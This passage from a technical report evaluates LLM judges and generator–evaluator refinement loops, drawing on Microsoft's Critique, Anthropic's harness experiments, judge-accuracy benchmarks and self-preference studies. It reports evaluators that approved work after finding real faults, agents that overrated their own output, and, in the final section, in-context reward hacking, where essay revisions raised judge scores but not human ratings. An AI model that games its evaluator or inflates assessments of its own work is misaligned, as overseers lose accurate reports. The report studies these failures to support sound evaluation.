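Microsoft also compared Critique with the single-model version of Researcher, again using GPT-5.2 as the judge. This comparison is much better evidence about the review step. gauravanand reports gains of 3.33 for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved, but the amount is not in the post's text. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten domains, all except academic questions and "needle in a haystack" tasks, which involve finding obscure information.

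If these gains are points on the same 0–100 scale, Critique's review step raised the overall score by about three points, less than half of the seven-point lead over Perplexity. The single-model version would already have been about four points ahead.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the review, because Critique also adds a model from another company and more computation. In the post, Microsoft doesn't say which model the single-model version uses. To separate these effects, Microsoft could have GPT review its own drafts, have Claude write reports alone, and give every version the same amount of computation.

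The statistical tests may also overstate the certainty of the gains. Microsoft evaluated each question in five runs but does not explain how the tests handled the repeated runs. Five results for one question are less informative than results for five different questions, so treating the repeated results as independent would make the p-values too small.

Other systems have since scored higher on DRACO, but with different judges. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard last updated in June, lists Claude Mythos 5 first with 86.4%, graded by Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's test and 58.8% in another company's test with a Gemini judge. The leaderboard does not include Researcher, and none of its scores are comparable with Microsoft's.

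### Anthropic's four design criteria

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes two experiments at Anthropic, one that produced web page designs and one that produced complete applications. Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too lenient at first, but making it more critical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

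In the design experiment, one agent wrote a web page and another scored it on four criteria:

- **Design quality:** Colours, typography, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood and identity.
- **Originality:** The page shows deliberate creative choices instead of templates, default components and clichés of AI design, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** Spacing, contrast, colour harmony and the hierarchy of text are technically sound.
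- **Functionality:** Users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

The first two criteria carried more weight because Claude already did well on the other two. Rajasekaran calibrated the evaluator by putting examples with detailed score breakdowns in its prompt. This brought its scores closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and made them drift less from one cycle to the next. The evaluator's scores therefore reflect one person's taste, and Rajasekaran does not report how often they matched other people's.

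Each design went through 5 to 15 cycles, and a full run took up to four hours. After each evaluation, the generator chose whether to refine the current design or start again in a different style. For a Dutch art museum, it had produced a polished but conventional dark-themed page by the ninth cycle. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors explored by moving through doorways. A loop that stopped at the first acceptable page would not have produced the gallery.

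Scores generally rose over successive cycles and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also became more complex over time. Keeping earlier versions is especially important when the generator can abandon a good design.

Both agents had the rubric's criteria in their prompts, and even the first designs, made before any evaluation, were noticeably better than those made without the criteria. As in RefineBench, some of the benefit came from telling the generator what good work required. A phrase in the criteria comparing the best designs to museum pieces had the side effect of making the results look more alike.

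### Testing the application instead of reading its code

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which turned a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner left out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in the plan could spread through all later work. The generator then built one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator and the evaluator exchanged written proposals until they agreed on what to build and how to test it. For one part of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

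The evaluator opened the application in a browser and used it as a person would, clicking buttons and checking what the program stored. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A feature that fell below the minimum score for any of these went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

Anthropic's earlier systems had produced applications that looked impressive but broke in use, so the evaluator had to run the applications it judged. In the game-making program, it found that the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. The code contained a function for filling the whole area, but the program did not trigger it correctly. A judge given only a screenshot could not have found this bug.

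Early versions of the evaluator were unreliable even with access to the application. They tested it superficially, or found real problems and then justified approving the work anyway. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and changed its instructions. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable, but it still missed some layout problems and bugs in less accessible features.

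### The cost of the full system

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a game-making program to a single agent and to the full system. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| System | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | The editors opened, but the game did not respond to the controls |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with some faults in its physics and level design |

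The full system took 18 times as long and cost about 22 times as much, consistent with the "over 20x" on Anthropic's page. In a later talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) repeated the figures of six hours and about $200. Prabaker called the system an expensive experiment rather than an efficient way to build an application.

A working game is worth more than a broken one, but this comparison covers only one run of each system. It also doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the planner expanded the request to 16 features and the full system therefore attempted a much larger program. A developer could have spent the $200 on about 22 runs of the single agent and looked for a working game among the results.

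### What a stronger model made unnecessary

Anthropic removed parts of the system as its models improved. An earlier version periodically cleared the agent's context (the text it can take into account) and passed written notes to a fresh session. This helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish work too early as it approached its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to show how assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date.

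With Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also stopped dividing the build into separate features. The evaluator tested the application after a complete build instead of after each feature. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built simpler applications without it.

Rajasekaran first removed many parts at once, but the simplified system failed to match the original's results, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one component at a time, which is a better way to find unnecessary parts than comparing the full system with a single agent.

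The simplified system built a music production program in a browser for $124.70. The costs by phase show where the money went:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
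| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| **Total** | **3 hours 50 minutes** | **$124.70** |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total, while the two rebuilds after them cost $42.77. Together, evaluation and revision added about 74% to both the cost and the time of the plan and first build. A developer who wants to save money should focus on avoiding unnecessary revisions, because a cheaper evaluator would save little and could cost more overall if it raised more false alarms.

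The evaluator still found important gaps. After the first build, users could not drag audio clips along the timeline. After the second, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone, and is unnecessary overhead otherwise. The formula in the first section leads to the same conclusion.

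### Outcomes: the evaluator becomes a product

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced a similar loop for developers, called "outcomes". A separate grader checks an agent's work against a rubric and sends back what needs to change. In Anthropic's internal tests, outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. Anthropic does not give the average gain or the extra cost.

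Spiral, a writing service, uses the feature with several agents. One agent takes requests and delegates the writing to others. The grader scores each draft against editorial principles and the user's style, and Spiral returns only drafts that pass.

Outcomes is still in beta. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the loop allows three iterations by default and at most 20. If it reaches the limit, it stops and reports this, but the unfinished work remains available.

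In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) demonstrate the loop on a one-page research brief about the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The grader opens every cited web page, searches for the exact quotation and checks that it supports the claim. It also checks whether the brief covers seven topics.

1. The first draft covered five topics adequately. It gave no figure for demand charges, which are fees based on peak electricity use, and cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company.
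2. The second draft included the missing figure and cited a document on the US financial regulator's website. The grader rejected this document because it was a press release, and the rubric required an annual or quarterly report.
3. The third draft cited the company's annual report, and the grader passed it.

The whole run took 12 minutes and 56 seconds. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders tend to approve everything unless the rubric requires evidence. If a rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, any paragraph on the subject will pass. Requiring a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs gives the grader something specific to check for.

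Even this strict grader apparently missed a fault. The rubric required figures from the company's most recent annual or quarterly report, but the brief that passed used results for 2024. The run took place in May 2026, and a listed US company would have filed several newer reports by then. The brief passed every citation check because the quotation was real and the source was official.

### Waiting time, evidence and the final verdict

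Microsoft says Researcher is designed to take longer than an ordinary Copilot chat, but it has not published how much time or how many tokens Critique adds. Among the dedicated research products in *DRACO*, average times ranged from about four minutes for Perplexity with Opus 4.6 to 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3 system. Anthropic's application builds took about four to six hours. A delay of several minutes may be acceptable for a report that would otherwise take someone a day to write, but neither design would suit a chatbot that has to answer while the user waits.

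The reviewers also had access to different evidence. Anthropic's application evaluator could press a button and see that nothing happened, and the grader in the charging example could open a cited page. Microsoft requires Critique's reviewer to check that claims have reliable citations, but does not say whether it opens the sources. Microsoft attributes the better citations mainly to better use of the sources already in the draft. A reviewer that sees only the draft and the material used to write it can detect an unsupported claim, but might miss a source that the drafting model misread or never found.

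Anthropic's evaluator was also limited with the music program because it could operate the controls but not hear the result. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners considered the program well developed but the music poor. More rounds with the same evaluator would probably not have fixed the music.

Microsoft used an LLM judge for the final verdict, with expert-written rubrics on 100 tasks. The gauravanand post includes no ratings from people who read the reports. At Anthropic, Rajasekaran personally tried the finished applications, which gave a check independent of the evaluator's scores. But Rajasekaran had also designed the system, knew which version had produced each application, and describes only a few examples.

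## How reliable judges are, and how their instructions change the result

Most of the systems described so far came with little evidence that their judges were right. REFINE's judge, for example, had a mean kappa of 0.95, but on only 25 reports. Larger tests from 2026 show that judges make more mistakes on long transcripts, and that the form of their instructions can matter as much as the choice of model.

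### Accuracy on research reports and coding transcripts

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,458 checks. In each check, the judge decides whether a piece of AI output meets a single criterion. Of these checks, 1,615 are on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 are on transcripts of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. If a criterion requires the agent to read every file before editing it, the judge has to find and examine every edit in the transcript.

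Two groups of people independently labelled all the checks and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808). The researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. They had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the benchmark leaves out some of the problems that real rubrics cause.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of how often the judge passes a criterion that the output meets and how often it rejects one that the output does not meet. These two rates are s and t from the first section, applied to criteria instead of drafts. The coding agents met 83% of their criteria, so a judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

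| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human labellers (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best of these judges, which date from spring 2026, were about as accurate as the two groups of labellers were on average. On the coding transcripts, however, the better group scored 94.8, well above any judge. The human scores are slightly inflated because the final labels came from the same two groups.

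Llama 3.1 8B, which also served as PEMAND's moderator, did barely better than guessing when judging research reports. PEMAND's utterances are much shorter, and additional training improved its moderator, so the result does not transfer directly. It is still a reason not to choose a judge mainly because it is cheap.

### Typical errors and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues read leading models' incorrect verdicts and found two common errors. Some judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, and others added requirements the criterion did not contain. In one case of the second error, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described GitHub's filter for copied public code because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

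In a refinement loop, an added requirement sends back a good draft with feedback that asks for something unnecessary.

The strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and lenient about research, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the opposite. A judge that is strict on one task may therefore be lenient on another.

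The same instruction can also help one judge and harm another. Telling judges to pass a criterion only when the evidence was explicit and complete raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These tests used a fifth of the benchmark. If the sample kept the original proportions, it had only about 29 unmet coding criteria, so small differences mean little.

Another way to improve a judge is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. With three to five votes, scores changed by about one point at most on research reports, and by between -0.1 and +4.3 points on coding transcripts.

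Voting helps only where the judge is usually right. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts raises an 80% chance of being right about a criterion to 89.6%, but lowers a 30% chance to 21.6%. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. Since different models make different mistakes, one vote from each of three models might correct more errors than three votes from one model, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

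### Checking all the criteria at once

With a ten-item rubric, a developer can make ten calls to the judge or put all ten criteria in a single call. The single call is much cheaper because the judge processes the draft once instead of ten times.

Combining criteria in one call, rather than checking one per call, changed the six tested judges' scores on research reports by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. The effect on coding transcripts was far worse. The table shows the change for five judges.

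| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 | −9.5 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 | +6.6 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 | −15.4 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 | −21.7 |

The isolated gain for GPT-OSS-120B is probably noise from the small sample, but the losses with four or five criteria are too large and consistent to dismiss. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full set of coding checks, so a loss of 35 points would leave it no better than guessing.

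*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. The researchers had judges assess medical conversations on each criterion alone and then on up to ten together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. When the researchers reran an evaluation unchanged, the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference. On scientific questions, changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also altered the verdicts.

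In one example, Qwen3-14B rated an answer about business ethics on a scale of 1 to 5. When it judged factual support alone, it gave a 3, and its explanation was that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. When the prompt included two other criteria, it gave factual support a 2, and its explanation was that the answer provided no factual evidence. The answer's comprehension score rose from 3 to 4. A generator revising the answer would have received different instructions depending on the judge's prompt.

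Judging criteria together can change a verdict without making it worse. On the medical conversations, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria when it judged them together and 72.9% when it judged them separately, perhaps because related criteria provided useful context. For the larger Qwen3-32B, agreement was slightly lower with the criteria together (81.5% against 83.0%).

The researchers also trained judges to reason about each criterion in a list as if it were the only one. For Qwen3-14B on scientific questions, this raised the share of answers with fully matching verdicts from 23% to 52%. But on the medical conversations, the model's agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by about one point or less. Peng and colleagues' human labels are therefore better evidence that combining criteria reduces accuracy, at least when the relevant facts are scattered through a long transcript.

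### Opposite verdicts on similar conversations

Vague criteria can make verdicts unpredictable even when the judge has the right evidence. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tested customer service agents with simulated customers and used an LLM judge to decide whether each agent had solved the customer's problem. Some customers had a locked SIM card, which the agent could not unlock, so the correct action was to transfer them to a person.

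Under identical instructions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each gave contradictory verdicts on similar conversations in which the agent transferred the job to a person. In one verdict the transfer was a success because the agent had found the cause and responded appropriately, while in another it was a failure because a person had to finish the job.

Under the original instructions, a transfer was acceptable only when absolutely necessary. Purwar and Choudhary rewrote them to mention locked SIM cards explicitly. This resolved two of the cases, but three others still received split verdicts. In a refinement loop, a wrong rejection could waste a round, and the feedback might also push the agent to attempt something it is not allowed to do.

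The choice of judge also had a large effect. GPT-5 passed up to 17 percentage points more conversations than GPT-4.1, with the largest gap in voice calls about telecom problems. GPT-5 correctly accepted justified transfers but also accepted some that it should have counted as failures. If a developer replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and left the gate unchanged, the system could release many more drafts even if the drafts were no better.

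Purwar and Choudhary propose giving the judge a list of the actions a correct solution normally requires, along with the actions the agent took. The judge would decide which of the listed actions were necessary in that conversation and whether the agent had carried them out.

### A calibrated judge for a shopping assistant

In *Build, Judge, Optimize*, Breen Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026) report better results with a judge that looks for this kind of concrete evidence. The judge assesses MAGIC, a grocery assistant from the delivery company DoorDash and its partner Metis. In MAGIC, one agent interprets the shopper's request and coordinates others that handle tasks such as searching for products and filling the cart.

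The judge reads the complete record of a conversation and answers yes/no questions. It first decides which criteria apply, then checks the confirmed actions and the final contents of the cart, so it does not have to rely on an agent's statement that it added an item. Shopping performance counts for 50% of the score, personalisation for 20%, safety for 20% and conversation quality for 10%. Some errors, such as a missing item, cause the whole conversation to fail.

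The researchers used software to search for instructions that brought the judge's verdicts closer to human labels. Agreement rose from 84.1% to 91.4%. How much of that agreement would be expected by chance depends on the share of verdicts that were passes. At 91.4% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.83 if half of all verdicts were passes and 0.66 if 85% were.

Breen Herrera and colleagues use the judge to improve the agents' instructions between versions, not to revise replies before shoppers see them. Optimising all the agents' instructions together scored 84.7%, compared with 77.1% for optimising each agent separately. Because the judge guided this process, its scores are weaker evidence than shoppers' ratings would be. The result still suggests that judging whole conversations can expose coordination problems that checks on single agents miss.

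### Three choices in the judge's instructions

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, from September 2026, provides the most detailed comparison of ways to instruct a judge. The researchers started with a common design, in which the judge assesses one criterion per call, writes a critique and then answers yes or no. They changed one part of it at a time:

- **Form of the verdict:** The judge gives a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no.
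- **Position of the critique:** The judge writes its critique after the verdict, or leaves it out.
- **Grouping of the criteria:** The judge assesses the whole rubric in one call.

The judges were a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a larger one, GPT-OSS-20B. They assessed medical and scientific answers from two generators, each with fewer than two billion parameters. This gave eight combinations of judge, generator and subject.

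The researchers measured accuracy against reference labels. To measure consistency, they had GPT-OSS-120B decide whether each critique supported its verdict. To measure stability, they repeated each judgment five times and tested whether the verdict changed when they told the judge to be more cautious or more generous.

They then used the judges' scores to train the generators and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the trained models on four tests. The last column of the table covers these 16 comparisons.

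| Change | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | Training results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | Higher in three of four settings with the small judge, lower in all four with the larger | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Higher in 7 of 8 | Better than yes/no in 10 of 16 |
| Critique after the verdict | Highest of the three options in 5 of 8 | Higher in 7 of 8 | Least affected by cautious or generous instructions in 7 of 8 | Best of the three options in 12 of 16 |
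| Whole rubric in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 | Much lower with the small judge, mixed with the larger | Less repeatable in 7 of 8 | Better than separate calls in 6 of 16 |

Ratings scored as more stable than yes-or-no verdicts partly because of how the researchers measured stability. Changing a rating from 6 to 7 reduces agreement by only a tenth of the maximum, while changing a verdict from yes to no reduces it to zero. If a gate requires at least a 7, that one-point change has the same effect as a change from no to yes.

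Putting the verdict before the critique made the judges more likely to pass a criterion. They recognised more of the criteria that answers met, but caught fewer of those that answers failed. The researchers suggest that a mistake in a weak judge's critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. But a critique written afterwards may just defend the verdict already given, so better consistency between the two does not show that either is correct.

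Leaving out the critique gave the most repeatable verdicts, but a generator would then have no feedback to act on. A refinement loop could collect verdicts first and request critiques only for the failed criteria, though the study did not test this.

Combining the criteria made the small judge pass more of them throughout the rubric, with the largest increase in the early and middle positions. It also became worse at telling answers apart. When it judged eight scientific answers per question, the share of questions on which all eight tied rose from 4.7% to 25.3% with one generator and from 2.6% to 33.8% with the other. The larger judge changed much less.

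### What the reference labels and training results can show

The reference labels in this study came from GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, not from people. Each label was the models' majority answer for yes/no verdicts and their average for ratings. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with stronger models, which can also be wrong. In Peng and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-OSS-120B was less accurate than the human labellers on both kinds of output. GPT-OSS-20B may also share some mistakes with GPT-OSS-120B, since they belong to the same model family.

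The training results also may not apply to live revision. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and adjusts the model based on the differences in their scores. If all eight get the same score, that question contributes nothing to training. Finer ratings make such ties less likely, which helps explain why they worked well. Training also averages errors over thousands of answers, which a live gate cannot do.

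In the study, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its yes/no verdicts, but training with the ratings produced better models in seven of eight comparisons.

### One revision guided by a judge

The researchers also tested revision without training, which is closer to the loops in this report. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct was the judge.

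1. The generator wrote an answer.
2. The judge read the question, the answer and the rubric, and chose one to three hints from a fixed list of eight, such as checking the facts or covering every part of the question.
3. In a separate call without the rubric, the judge used the hints to write specific feedback.
4. The generator rewrote the answer once, and the new version became the final one.

GPT-OSS-120B then graded the answers against the rubric. The average score rose in all eight combinations of judge, generator and subject, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The Qwen3-30B-A3B judge produced a larger gain than the GPT-OSS-20B judge in every matched comparison. The grader was from the GPT-OSS family, so bias toward that family cannot explain the Qwen judge's advantage.

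The design limits how much of the rubric can leak into the feedback. The judge picks one to three hints from a set of eight, which allows only 92 combinations, and none of the hints contains an answer. RefineBench's feedback sometimes gave the generator the solution. Like RefineBench's judge, though, this judge still needed a rubric written for each question to choose the hints.

The experiment compared the revised answers only with the first drafts. It did not test revision without feedback or with feedback from a judge that had never been given the rubric, so it is unclear how much the rubric contributed. Both judges were also much larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, so their comments may have supplied facts the generator lacked. Average gains do not show how many good answers the revision made worse.

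### Choosing from several answers

The same judges were also useful for selecting answers. In the best-of-N test, a generator wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to each question. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 using the full rubric, and the system kept the highest-scoring one. GPT-OSS-120B again did the final grading.

The answers the judge selected scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. The average quality of the candidates hardly changed, so the improvement came from the judge's choices.

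As with revision, the judge had the rubric that the grader later used. A judge without it would probably make worse choices. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, for example, missed most of the possible improvement when it scored replies separately.

These results do not show whether revision or selection works better for the same number of model calls. Revision took four calls per question, while selection took eight with four answers and 80 with 40. The published figures are also not directly comparable, because the revision result is a range across settings and the selection results are averages.

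In a third method, beam search, the judge scored unfinished answers and the generator continued only the highest-scoring ones. With the largest budget and the Qwen judge, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's medical score from 26.4 to 52.3. But it never improved Llama's scientific answers, which scored 55.1 without search, between 40.5 and 45.7 with the smallest budget, and at most 54.8 with the largest. A promising opening is apparently hard to recognise before the answer is complete. Judges that check each turn of a conversation have a similar problem.

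### Judges that favour their own output

In Self-Refine and PEMAND, the same model writes the text and judges it. This is risky if models prefer their own work, but that preference is hard to measure, because a judge may also give its own answers high scores when they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out this problem and proposes comparing the judge's scores with trusted reference judgments.

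Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that software can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed and calculated this ratio:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

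A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On an instruction-following test, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two of them, including Qwen3 235B at 1.30. On programming tasks, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 got 97% of the programming verdicts right, but its few errors were heavily concentrated in its own programs. The ratio remained high when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, except in the easiest group.

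Self-preference weakens a gate by letting more bad drafts through. In the first section's example, the judge passes 40% of bad drafts. If it were 50% more likely to pass bad drafts it wrote itself, it would pass 60% of those. If 60% of drafts were good at the start, the gain from one round would then fall from 10.8 percentage points to 6.8.

Some models were not biased towards themselves. A test on medical conversations used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than four points out of 100, but the Llama models judged their own failures slightly more harshly than those of unrelated models. Across all the judges, self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

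The layout of the judgment also affects self-preference. In the instruction-following test, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked each output against a rubric. Checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more of it than checking all of them together, although checking them separately usually improves accuracy. Direct comparison worked better in Landesberg's test, so a developer has to weigh its accuracy against this bias. The bias matters less when both versions come from the same generator, because the judge would tend to favour them equally. It matters more in a system such as Microsoft's Critique, where one company's model rewrites another's draft and a judge from either model family might favour the version from its own family.

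### Self-preference in newer models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Every model answered each question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The study measured a judge's bias as the difference between the rank it gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias was two places.

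All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows five of them.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers (1 is best) | Bias in places | Other answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

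Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but most other judges also ranked Claude's answer first, so its bias was smaller than that of either GPT model. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

Obvious safeguards had little effect on the bias. On a sample of 100 questions, judges without a rubric still showed a bias of 1.26 places. On a sample of 200, revealing the names of the models that wrote the answers reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to features such as style and reasoning habits rather than to a model's name.

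Ansari and colleagues also had the models conduct 200 consultations with simulated patients and then judge the transcripts. The average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on the number of turns.

Choosing a different model from the same company may not help. Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it does not show how strongly judges favoured the other model in their family.

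Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. In the instruction-following test by Pombal and colleagues, a five-family panel reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A panel can also be wrong. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doctors had not finished reviewing the medical answers, so the results could show that a judge disagreed with the others but not which of them was correct.

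The judges also tended to prefer longer text. For the doctors' questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and for six-turn consultations the difference was three places. These comparisons controlled for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer, but longer answers may also have contained more useful information. Revisions often add material, so a refinement loop could raise its scores partly by making replies longer.

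## An essay-editing experiment in which judge and human scores diverged

A judge's biases can do more damage in a refinement loop than on fixed text, because the generator revises its draft in response to them. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these revisions could raise scores without improving the writing. The experiment used college application essays and two now-old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

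The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model's parameters to earn a higher score. In a refinement loop, the parameters stay fixed and only the text changes. Pan and colleagues counted a loop as reward hacking if the judge's scores diverged significantly from human scores on the same rubric. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, from the same year, studied harmful side effects instead, such as social media posts that become more toxic as a model rewrites them to attract engagement.

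### Author, judge and human raters

The researchers started with 23 human-written essays. One model played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. In each round, the judge wrote suggestions and scored the essay from 1 to 10, both overall and on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The author then rewrote the essay. Every run had five rounds and no gate.

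Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds. This gave four combinations, and therefore 92 runs per model.

The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same run. An "offline" judge also scored each version. This was the same model with the same rubric, but it received only one essay at a time and did not influence the revisions.

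### The two score curves

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Conventions was the only criterion on which both scores kept rising. On depth, details and style, the human scores either stopped rising after the first round or fell in the last few rounds.

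The gap was smaller with GPT-4. In the middle rounds, the judge again gave higher scores than people did, but people's scores rose towards the end. Stopping early would have helped with GPT-3.5 but lowered quality somewhat with GPT-4.

For GPT-3.5, the gap also varied with how many earlier rounds the author and judge were shown. When both were shown the same number, the gap was clear, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. However, each combination had only 23 runs, and finding a significant gap in one condition but not in another does not prove that the conditions differ.

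Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, misread the rubric in the same way, and that the edits exploit this shared error. That is hard to reconcile with the scores from the offline judge, which was also the same model but stayed close to human scores. If the essays had exploited a fixed weakness in GPT-3.5, the offline judge should have overrated them too. Much of the inflation probably came from the conversation history in the judge's prompt.

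### One essay over three rounds

In one GPT-3.5 run, the essay was about a student who learns to inspire a choral speaking team instead of forcing its members to practise. The judge in this run also rated a fifth item, originality.

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After round 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| After round 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
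| After round 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first revision mostly paraphrased the original. The judge then asked for more reflection on how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author made small changes to the opening and added two general sentences saying that the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. These came after the joke about the team's success that had ended the original. The judge praised the deeper reflection and raised the depth score from 7 to 9.

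In round 3, the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered its score for details by two points and for depth by one.

### How a loop exploits the judge's errors

The essay suggests how a loop can raise scores without improving the text:

1. The judge has a consistent error, such as treating any statement about a lesson learned as deep reflection.
2. Its feedback asks for more of what it overrates.
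3. The generator adds it, and the score rises.
4. The next round starts from the new text, so the addition usually stays.
5. Faults that the judge overlooks receive no feedback, and rewriting can introduce more of them.

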